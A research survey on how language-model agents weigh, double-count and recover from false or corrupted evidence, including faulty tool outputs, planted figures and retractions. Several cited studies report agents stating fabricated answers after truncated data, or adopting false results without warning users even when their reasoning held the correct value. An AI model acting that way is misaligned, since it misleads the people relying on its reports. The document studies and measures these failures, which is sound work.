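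*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how repetition affects models' acceptance of false claims about invented people. The 14-billion-parameter model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, went from 6% to 71%. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 50% and 44%, so neither model was simply multiplying likelihood ratios. A note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to these two models, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of three copies from 76% to zero. *Whose Facts Win?*, a 2026 study of source preferences, found that repetition can also reverse a model's preference for the more credible source.

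Newer models can do much better when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. At two intermediate levels of dependence, three agreeing reports should count as 1.70 and 1.27 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.002 of both values. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, counted three exact copies as about 2.9 reports.

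Telling a model to count each source only once is not a safe general fix. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it hurt Haiku, Opus and Sol when the reports had independent errors. Opus and Sol did worse because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

An agent can also overrate a source. Suppose the file of supplier terms is right only six times in ten, but the agent thinks it is right 99 times in a hundred. A false entry then gives odds of 99:1 instead of 1.5:1, and the agent needs three clean reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, before it favours the truth. If the source is wrong more often than right and keeps producing new reports, each batch will tend to make the agent more confident in the error.

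Models react to how a claim reaches them. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how far one new sentence shifted a model's probability for a hypothesis about an everyday scene. On average, all 15 model configurations shifted in the right direction. Thirteen of them shifted less when the sentence began with "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned. The data don't include correct probabilities, so they can't show whether this difference was the right size.

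### Learning that the source was corrupt

Clean reports outweigh a false report but leave its ratio in the calculation. If the agent instead learns that the summary was unrelated to the truth, the summary's ratio becomes 1, because it was equally likely to give 60 days whatever the real term was. The odds return from 9:1 to 1:1 without any clean evidence about the payment term. Even the agent at 59,049:1 returns to even odds if it can trace all five documents to the same corrupt source. An agent that has already read two clean reports moves from 1:9 to 1:81, the same odds as the control.

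To remove the effect of a false report, an agent needs a record of where its evidence came from. An agent at even odds may have read nothing, or it may have read one false report and one true one. If it stored only the odds, it can't determine what to remove. It also has to learn how the source's reports relate to the truth. If an attacker plants only wrong figures, a planted "60 days" is evidence against 60, so its likelihood ratio is below 1.

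Often the agent only suspects corruption. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that the summary is corrupt, in which case each claim in it is as likely to be asserted whether true or false, with probability one half. If the summary is sound, each claim is right nine times in ten. The ratio for "60 days" then falls from 9 to about 6.1:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.86}{0.14} \approx 6.1$$

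Once other documents establish that the term is 30 days, the chance that the summary is corrupt rises to $0.05/0.14$, or about 36%. This also weakens the summary's other claims. For example, the ratio for its statement that the contract covers exports falls from 6.1 to about 3.1. A Bayesian agent trusts that statement less, by an amount that depends on how likely corruption is, whereas C2 made the agent drop it entirely.

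A language model can correctly judge a report to be wrong and still use it in its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had models judge proposed solutions to logic problems, then gave them the same solutions as outside evidence while they solved the problems. Models that had correctly rejected a solution still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases.

### Uncertain evidence and the order of inputs

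So far each report has been something that the agent definitely read. But an agent may be unsure what a document says, for instance because a scan is blurred. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of $E$ to $q$ and tells the agent nothing else, then for any other claim $A$

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = q\,P(A \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid \neg E)$$

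With $q = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning.

Suppose a contract's payment term is either 30 or 60 days. The probability that the March cash forecast needs an entry is 0.95 if the term is 30 days and 0.05 if it is 60. A blurred summary moves the agent to 0.9 for 60 days, which puts the probability that the forecast needs an entry at 0.14. Reading the contract then moves the agent to 0.1 for 60 days, and the probability that the forecast needs an entry rises to 0.86. The agent's belief about the forecast recovers together with its belief about the payment term because it has kept the same conditional probabilities. This fails if the agent ever assigns probability 1 to 60 days, because 30 days then has probability 0 and ordinary conditional probabilities given 30 days are undefined.

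Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of inputs can matter. If the agent reads the contract first and the summary second, it ends up assigning the error a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. This happens because the number $q$ sets the agent's new belief, so a later input about the same question overrides an earlier one. The agent can avoid this by recording how much each input should change its belief. A ratio of 9 for the summary and 1/9 for the contract gives even odds in either order. When reports depend on each other, the agent has to judge each one in light of those before it, but if it does so correctly, the order still doesn't affect the final odds.

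Language models often fail this test. Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models give to the answers they favoured before any evidence arrived. In odds form, their law is

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{w} \times \text{effect of the message}$$

A Bayesian has $w = 1$. In arithmetic tests of nine open-weight models, $w$ ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, and it was lower when a tool supplied the number than when a user stated it.

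Whether this helps the agent recover depends on the order of the reports. Take $w = 0.5$ and let each message have the correct ratio. After one false report and then one clean one, the agent's odds for the error are 1:3, while a Bayesian's are 1:1, so the agent recovers faster. But if both read two clean reports first and the false one last, the Bayesian ends at 1:9 and the agent ends at about 1.7:1 in favour of the error, because it gives less weight to the earlier clean reports.

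Order effects also appear in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), where models acted as decision-makers in simulated trials. When weak evidence of guilt followed strong evidence, conviction rates fell sharply. Telling the models to update as Bayesians did not remove the effect.

### When errors fade without a correction

Some facts change over time, so old errors about them become less important. Suppose the supplier has a 10% chance each month of switching between 30 and 60 days, and the agent knows this. An agent that gives 60 days a probability of 0.9 will lower it to 0.82 after a month, even if it reads nothing new. The control stays at 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth every month, from 0.40 at the start to 0.04 after ten months.

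Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved a general version of this. Let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be two probability distributions over the state of a system, such as the control's and the corrupted agent's. Both pass through the same random transition $Q$ and become $\varphi'$ and $\psi'$. The distance between them is the relative entropy $D[\varphi \,\|\, \psi] = \sum_i \varphi_i \ln(\varphi_i/\psi_i)$. Then

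$$D[\varphi' \,\|\, \psi'] \le (1-\gamma)\,D[\varphi \,\|\, \psi], \qquad \gamma = \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min\big[Q(j \mid i),\, Q(j \mid k)\big]$$

The mixing rate $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap between any two states' next-step probabilities. The theorem guarantees fading only if $\gamma$ is above zero, so every pair of states must be able to reach some common state in one step. For the supplier, $\gamma$ is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$.

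If a fact is fixed, $\gamma$ is zero and time alone does not correct an error about it. For example, the payment term on the 1 March invoice stays the same even if the supplier changes its terms every month. An agent could therefore remain wrong about that invoice indefinitely, even after its error about the current term has faded.

An agent that allows for the term changing at random can recover even from a false report it treated as certain. If it gives 30 days a probability of zero today, it must give it 0.1 next month, and clean reports can then raise that probability further. But this fading only makes the agent less sure, so it still needs clean evidence to learn the current term. Some memory systems that store probabilities fade them deliberately. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes one in which true beliefs decay along with false ones.

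Recurring errors can still stay bounded. Boyen and Koller show that if each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the expected total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/\gamma$, which for the supplier is five times one month's error. This expectation assumes that observations follow the model's probabilities, but an attacker's reports need not.

The mixing rate can also be tiny when an error links many facts. For $N$ independent yes-or-no facts that each flip with probability $\delta$, the rate for the whole system is at most $(4\delta)^{N/2}$. With ten facts and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.0003, compared with a rate of 0.1 for a single fact. Boyen and Koller prove that this slowdown does not occur if the mistaken distribution treats the facts as independent.

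### How closely do language models follow Bayes' rule?

In Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Llama-3.1-70B played two-player poker and stated probabilities for the opponent's hand. The study compared 1,084 of these beliefs with two exact calculations, one using only the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The stated beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the actions. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, even though the updates were too large. The size of the updates had almost nothing to do with the strength of the evidence, so a strong correction might move such an agent no further than a weak one.

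Models update their beliefs far more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify an invented protein from among eight classes using up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and described how each experiment worked. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below a Bayesian reasoner's. With reasoning, recent open-weight models almost matched the Bayesian reasoner, and Gemma-4-31B matched it throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason, but it matched the Bayesian reasoner once it could run code.

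Li and colleagues directly measured how much new evidence it takes to move an old belief. They showed models either a record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts, added 16 new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. It should be worth 64 in both cases. Across nine open-weight models, the record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote out the counts and added them up, and the old evidence was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

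When an agent compresses its context by replacing the original evidence with a summary, a false belief could become much easier or much harder to correct, even if the agent's current answer stays the same.

To update its beliefs correctly, an agent also needs accurate inputs. Filbry and colleagues gave the models every probability they needed, and Shao and colleagues stated which reports shared a source. An accounts agent has to estimate for itself how often a file of supplier terms is wrong and whether five documents trace back to one author. Identifying a shared source is hard even for dedicated software. When Metales and colleagues had language models reword 200 news articles, their text-similarity detector linked none of the new versions to the originals.

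## Do agents recover when clean tool results return during the same task?

An agent that has read one false tool result usually still reaches the right answer if its later tool calls return correct information. It does much worse if the tool keeps returning bad results, or if the correction is in a document it never opens. The payment agent would therefore usually recover from one faulty summary, but would do much worse if the database itself were faulty.

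An agent can recover only from an error it has adopted, so it helps to know first how often false results replace correct beliefs.

### How often a false result displaces a correct belief

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as text readers and object detectors. They asked the underlying model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for its best answer just before and just after each tool call. An automatic annotator could check the tool's output against the image for 802 sampled calls. In 309 of these, the tool was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 (13.9%). This figure is rough because two runs of the annotator disagreed on 35% of the calls.

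Liu and colleagues also tested tool outputs that directly contradicted the agent's answer. Not all errors do, since a detector may misplace a chair when the question is about a car. They gave the agent photographs known to contain a certain object, along with a detector report that found no such object. The model's probability that the object was visible fell to 0.142, compared with 0.993 after a correct report. Instructing the agent to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.461.

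Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 language models on questions that each model could answer correctly without a tool. They then gave each model a tool whose results contained a plausible false answer. On average, the models adopted the false answer on 56.4% of these questions when the tool was web search, 33.5% when it was a code executor, and 26.8% when it was another language model that summarised documents.

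Some deference to a search engine is reasonable, because a fact may have changed since the model was trained. But the rate for web search was above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results.

Arithmetic doesn't go out of date either, and whether agents adopted a false arithmetic result depended heavily on how it reached them. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the code executor's false results when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool at all, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap.

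An agent can work out the right number and still report the wrong one. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false result from the code executor. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for one model and 96% for the other, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false result from search or code included a warning to the user.

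### Strong beliefs can be lost too

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to difficult exam-style questions with and without access to Python and Wikipedia. Tools helped when the model started with little confidence in the correct answer and hurt when it started with a lot. This suggests that agents don't give up only the beliefs they hold weakly.

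They explain this with a model of how far an agent moves towards what its tools suggest. In log-odds,

$$\text{revised belief} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{initial belief} + \lambda\times\text{tool-based belief}$$

Each belief is the log-odds of the correct answer, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the authority the agent gives the tool. If the tool-based belief is weaker than the initial one, any $\lambda$ above zero lowers the agent's confidence in the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best $\lambda$ is zero whenever the initial belief is at least as strong as the expected tool-based belief.

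The theorem assumes that the agent averages the two beliefs. Suppose the agent starts at 9:1 odds for the correct answer and receives independent evidence that alone would justify 3:1 for the same answer. A Bayesian agent multiplies these odds and ends at 27:1, so the weaker evidence still helps. An agent that averages with $\lambda = 1/2$ ends at about 5.2:1, less confident than before. The theorem therefore describes what can go wrong when an agent gives a tool result too much weight relative to what it already knew, and it gives an ideal reasoner no reason to ignore its tools.

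The data fit this description, though less strongly than the headline figures suggest. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, Zhao and colleagues split cases by whether the initial belief in the correct answer was stronger than the estimated tool-based belief. When it was stronger, a correct answer became a wrong one in 15.2% of cases, compared with 0.5% of the other cases. But a model with a weak initial belief often does not have the correct answer to begin with, so the 0.5% figure is low almost automatically.

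To estimate how many losses to expect from the starting confidence and the usual size of belief changes alone, the researchers shuffled the observed changes among questions from the same dataset and of similar difficulty. The probability of the correct answer fell from above one half to below it in 15.3% of the real cases and 10.2% of the shuffled ones, so about a third of the real losses were in excess of that estimate.

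Clean evidence can damage a belief as well as repair it. In one example, a model had to find the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. It gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which listed both 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85,3). Python confirmed that both were right, but the model then switched to an option that gave only the number, again with a probability of 0.99. In a human audit of 240 tool-assisted runs with wrong answers, the model had misinterpreted correct evidence in 15% of cases.

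### One misleading result, then clean ones

The closest test of the payment case is *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 3,175 runs in which one important tool output was false, irrelevant or missing and all later calls returned clean results. Of the judged runs, 87.5% still ended correctly, but models differed greatly. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 recovered at rates of 94% to 98%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at 71% to 78%. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually did not notice when fluently written evidence was wrong.

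These runs all succeeded originally, which favours recovery because the agent could answer the question and its search had already taken it in the right direction. But agents vary from run to run, so some of these runs would fail if continued again from the same point without any corruption. Some of the 12.5% that ended wrongly may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to the corruption.

An agent might also appear to recover without using the clean results. HotpotQA's questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, so an agent could answer correctly from its training alone and still be counted as recovered.

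Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They ran the same agent with the same prompt, tools and eight-step limit, and changed only the text that its tool calls returned. In the no-feedback control, the agent ran the same loop but received no evidence about the question. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 HotpotQA questions. F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps in wording with the reference answer, and 100 is a perfect score.

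| Condition | What the searches returned | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct evidence | 44.8 | 33.7% |
| Misleading, then clean | A related but unhelpful page first, correct evidence afterwards | 39.1 | 29.7% |
| No feedback | No evidence | 22.3 | 15.3% |
| Plausible distractors | Related but unhelpful pages every time | 9.5 | 6.7% |
| Shuffled | Off-target paragraphs every time | 4.7 | 2.0% |

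The agent that received one misleading page and then clean evidence did much better than the agent without evidence, so it must have used the later results. Compared with the clean condition, constant distractors lowered the score by 35.3 points and a single distractor lowered it by 5.7. Clean results from the second search onwards therefore recovered about 84% of the loss.

The remaining 5.7 points could come from the agent spending one of its eight steps on a useless search, rather than from a false belief. The experiment didn't include an agent whose first search returned nothing, which would have lost the same step without reading anything misleading.

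Zhang and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B. This is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 39.1 when only the first result was a distractor. The kind of misleading text may have mattered, since an unrelated paragraph could misdirect the search more than a page on a related subject.

One false result did more harm in a test with math problems. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 problems and tools such as a calculator and an equation solver. They altered at most one tool result per trial, nearly always the first. Both models answered every graded problem correctly with clean tools. With one false result and no special checks, Haiku was right in 72.4% of trials (95% confidence interval 55.2% to 86.2%) and Sonnet in 81.5% (66.7% to 96.3%).

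The intervals are wide because each figure rests on fewer than 30 trials, but the drop is clear. A likely reason is that these agents had less need to call a tool again. A HotpotQA question requires several facts, so the agent keeps searching and finds clean evidence whether or not it suspects an error. An agent that asks a solver for the roots of an equation can submit the answer immediately, without making the second call that would have returned the genuine result.

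### When the tool keeps returning bad results

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every model did worse with lasting corruption than with no evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with clean results, 52.7 without evidence and 2.8 with shuffled paragraphs. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in the same three conditions was 84.2%, 67.1% and 11.0%.

Much of the collapse seems to be a failure to stop searching and answer from memory, so it doesn't mean that the agents believed something false. The shuffled paragraphs came from real pages and were mostly just off topic. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it generally kept searching until almost none were left. Guessing among FEVER's labels would score at least 33% on average, so an agent that scored 11% was probably often declining to give a verdict.

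A small test with a calculator gives better evidence of false beliefs. The calculator returned integers that were wrong by about 10%, and always gave the same wrong value for the same expression. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of school mathematics problems with the correct calculator, 52% without its results and 14% with the false ones. Since the agent could solve about half of the problems unaided, the false numbers must have made it fail many that it would otherwise have solved.

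GPT-4o tolerated a single bad result much better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it failed just as badly when the corruption continued. A test with one false document can therefore make a model look robust when it would fail with a faulty database. The failure under continued corruption matches the Bayesian prediction that when an agent trusts a source too much, each new report from that source makes the error harder to undo.

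Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict from the first tool call whether a run would fail, using simple features such as the word overlap between the question and the title of the first page. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor had an AUC of 0.796 on a mixture of runs with clean, shuffled and distractor results. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On runs with one misleading result followed by clean ones, the AUC fell to 0.516. They infer that an early error doesn't decide the outcome if clean evidence follows.

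The inference is probably right, but the drop in AUC is only weak evidence for it, and the F1 of 39.1 is more convincing. The predictor had presumably learned largely to distinguish relevant first pages from irrelevant ones. In the new runs, the first page was always a distractor, so this difference could no longer separate successes from failures. The AUC could therefore have fallen even if the first page had done lasting harm.

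### Why silent errors are harder

Recovery also depends on whether the agent has any reason to look for clean evidence. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested temporary and permanent tool faults. Some produced explicit error messages, while others silently returned plausible but wrong content. The recovery rate was around 37% lower when the fault was silent.

Kraishan found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values. Noticing a fault didn't clearly lead to recovery. Agents that noticed a given type of fault recovered more often, but the difference was no longer significant after Kraishan controlled for the model.

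Incomplete results seem especially misleading. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs with faulty tools. Agents stated a specific wrong answer in 38.3% of runs after receiving data that was cut short but looked plausible. When the system denied them access, they admitted failure in 78.1% of runs. A list of supplier terms that is missing its last page may therefore be riskier for an accounts agent than a file it can't open.

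### Sceptical prompts and repeated queries

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent that its tools may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA with 30%, 50% and 70% of results corrupted. The warning raised F1 by 2.9 to 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains are small compared with the drop the corruption caused.

They also tested a repeated-query check. For each search, the environment drew two results independently and passed one to the agent only if their wording was similar enough. Otherwise, the agent received a message that the search had found nothing. The check blocked every corrupted result, but it changed Qwen's F1 by only 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

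A perfect filter can do little because the agent still needs an answer after the bad result is removed. With no evidence, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama 2.9. The same pattern appeared within Qwen. At 70% corruption, the check raised its success rate by 27.4 percentage points on the 73 questions it could answer without tools. On the other 227, the rate fell by 1.3 points, which is within chance. The results weren't consistent enough to meet the threshold Zhang and colleagues had set in advance, so they treat the explanation as tentative.

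The check also rejected good evidence. At 30% corruption, about 70% of single results would have been clean, but the check accepted only 527 of 1,043, or 51%. This is close to the 49% expected if a result passed only when both draws were clean ($0.7 \times 0.7$). At 70% corruption, it accepted just 8%, leaving the agent with almost no evidence.

The check caught every error only because the two draws were independent. If a company's database wrongly lists a payment term as 60 days, it will return 60 days both times, and the agent may become more confident in the error. The calculator that repeated its wrong values would also have passed such a check. To catch a consistently wrong source, an agent has to consult a different source or test the tool on a question whose answer the agent already knows.

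Yang and colleagues tested several instructions on agents whose tools were consistently wrong. Telling the agent to check conflicting results with further tool use reduced adoption of false answers from 75.4% to 70.0% with web search, and from 40.2% to 30.4% with the code executor. This instruction had almost no effect on accuracy when the tools were correct. Telling the agent to compare results with its own knowledge reduced adoption slightly more for search, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

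Further searches couldn't help much in this test because they returned the same false answer. But the code executor multiplied every number in its output by the same factor for a given problem, so an agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew.

The wording of a warning can matter more when the agent already has a good answer. Zhao and colleagues collected clues that had misled confident models, then gave the models the same clues in different prompts with the tools switched off. The models changed to a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases when the prompt presented the clue as a tool result, and in 19.1% when it also limited the clue's authority. The rate was highest, at 69.2%, when the prompt framed the clue as part of a reflection. Because Zhao and colleagues chose clues that had already done harm, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary tool use, but they show that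 framing affects how often the same clue misleads a model.

### A compulsory second look

A general instruction to be careful may have no effect. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed silent errors in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it. Kraishan points out that this differs from *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study in which a short disclaimer helped models detect errors from a broken calculator. Those models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error in the middle of a longer task.

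Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi had much more success with a compulsory check than with two optional checks that the agent could request while working. In the compulsory check, when the agent submitted its answer, the program prompted it to review its reasoning and tool use and then submit again. The table gives accuracy in trials with one false tool result, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

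| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special check | 72.4% (55.2–86.2) | 81.5% (66.7–96.3) |
| Compulsory review | 100% (87.7–100) | 100% (87.2–100) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% (65.5–93.1) | 80.0% (64.0–96.0) |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% (65.5–93.1) | 84.6% (69.2–96.2) |

The improvement from compulsory review was statistically significant for Haiku ($p = 0.0078$) but not quite for Sonnet ($p = 0.0625$), which had fewer errors to correct. Review also led each model to challenge a correct result in one of 31 trials with clean tools.

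The optional checks did little because the agents rarely used them. They used the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the separate calculation in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in all 7 trials with the reviewer and in 18 of the 19 with the calculation. The checks might work less well if agents always had to use them, since an agent may ask for help mainly when the error is easy to spot.

Compulsory review probably succeeded in part because the tools were working again. In 50 of its 55 corrupted trials, the agent made another tool call after the false result, and in 11 of these it repeated the same call and received the true value. If the calculator had stayed broken, repeating the call would have seemed to confirm the error. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools, so an agent that became suspicious had a good fallback, which Llama lacked on HotpotQA.

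### Clean evidence that the agent doesn't use

So far, recovery has mostly failed because clean evidence never arrived or the agent didn't ask for it. But sometimes an agent has the correct information and still fails to recover. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded a wrong answer that a model gave without evidence, inserted it into a conversation as the assistant's earlier reply, and supplied passages containing the correct answer. Given the same passages, Nemotron-3-Nano, an open-weight model, was 16.1 percentage points less accurate with the wrong reply in the conversation than without it.

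The loss grew to 32.9 points when a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. In the same situation, gpt-oss-120b lost 12.6 points, but when it stopped giving a correct answer, it more often declined to answer than repeated the error. So a drop in accuracy caused by a false claim doesn't always mean that the claim persisted.

In a smaller experiment with 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues let the agents search. They placed a page with the answer at the top of the first list of results, but the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the agent's context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. But Nemotron still used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage. For the payment agent, seeing the contract in the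 search results may not be enough, because the agent also has to open it and then stop searching.

Agents also often fail to act on evidence of an error in longer tasks that go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something in the run flagged a problem in 31% of cases, but no response removed the error.

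Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, whereas *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only runs that had originally succeeded. They therefore can't show how often contrary evidence works, because their sample excludes runs in which an agent used it and succeeded. Their results do show that making evidence available is a weak safeguard, since an agent can receive a correction and carry on as before.

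### Results on newer models

Several of the clearest results come from old models. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* includes gpt-4.1 and Llama-3.3. The gap between gpt-4.1 and Llama-3.3 suggests that newer models may recover more reliably, but the available tests don't show that the problem has gone away.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on part of their search task. Each model adopted the plausible false answer about half the time. On questions it had answered correctly without a tool, the rate was 33.3% to 40.0%. That is lower than the 56.4% average for the main group of 14 models, but the questions differed, so the comparison is loose. The search results stayed false throughout, so the test measures resistance to an error rather than recovery from one.

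*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that work with misleading evidence, includes three selected runs in which GPT-5.4 gave a false answer after answering correctly in a clean version of the task. In two of them, the agent had already received records that refuted the false answer. In one of these two, where it had to choose a supplier, it had also received a certificate identifying the right one. These runs show that a 2026 model can keep a false answer after reading the evidence against it, but three hand-picked runs can't give a failure rate.

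None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model tested with one false result followed by working tools was Claude Sonnet 5, which gave the wrong answer in 5 of 27 trials when run without a special check.

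## Do models drop a claim when its support is withdrawn, and keep what still stands?

Sometimes an agent learns that one of its sources was unreliable without learning the correct answer. Suppose the accounts agent has read a summary and a contract that both give a supplier's payment term as 30 days. The finance department then withdraws the summary because someone compiled it from the wrong files. A retraction like this removes evidence for a claim without providing evidence against it. The contract still supports 30 days, so the agent should keep that belief. If the summary had been its only source, the agent should no longer have a view on the payment term.

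Contrary evidence is easier to handle than a retraction, because a document that gives 45 days contradicts the old answer and also supplies a new one. After a retraction, the agent has to work out what the remaining evidence supports. In AGM terms, this is contraction rather than revision.

Many small and medium-sized models handle withdrawn support badly, often giving up a correct conclusion because one of the reasons for it has been withdrawn. Some larger models rarely make this mistake, and most models do better when they reason in writing before answering.

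### Why the withdrawn text stays

A program that stores its beliefs as a list can retract one by deleting it and recomputing whatever depended on it. A language model can't delete text from its own context, so the withdrawn document stays alongside the notice of withdrawal. The model has to identify which passage the notice refers to and stop relying on it.

The agent's earlier answer also stays in the context, and it may still hold information from the withdrawn evidence. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute and store sets of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Later tokens draw on these numbers through a mechanism called attention. When the agent wrote "30 days", the model computed the numbers for those tokens partly from the summary, so a later token that attends only to this answer can still pick up information from it. Even if the agent's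 program cleared the summary from the context, the words "30 days" would remain.

A retraction can also have no effect. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) identified 217 academic studies that had been retracted or raised similar concerns, and asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model may have had no information about the retractions, or it may have failed to connect them with the studies.

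### A choice between three candidates

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, made sure the notice reached the model. In their simplest task, the model must choose the one of three candidates who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the question. B still has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same.

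In a matched version, B swaps scores with another candidate, so A has 9 and B has 7. The model again starts with B because of the priority, but this time it should switch to A after the withdrawal. In both versions, the original evidence and the model's first answer remain in the context.

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before support for a claim was withdrawn, the models were almost always right. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. The table shows the averages and the results for five of the models, with and without a short written explanation before the answer.

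| Model | Should stay, direct answer | Should change, direct answer | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

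The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always rejected B and picked the best remaining answer would be right every time the answer should change. It would also be wrong every time the answer should stay B. OLMo-3-7B behaved almost exactly this way when answering directly.

Five of the ten models scored below 30% and the other five above 60%, so the average of 46.7% doesn't describe a typical model. Qwen3-14B was able to compare the remaining scores, since it did so nearly every time when it had to write out a reason. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1% without any reasoning.

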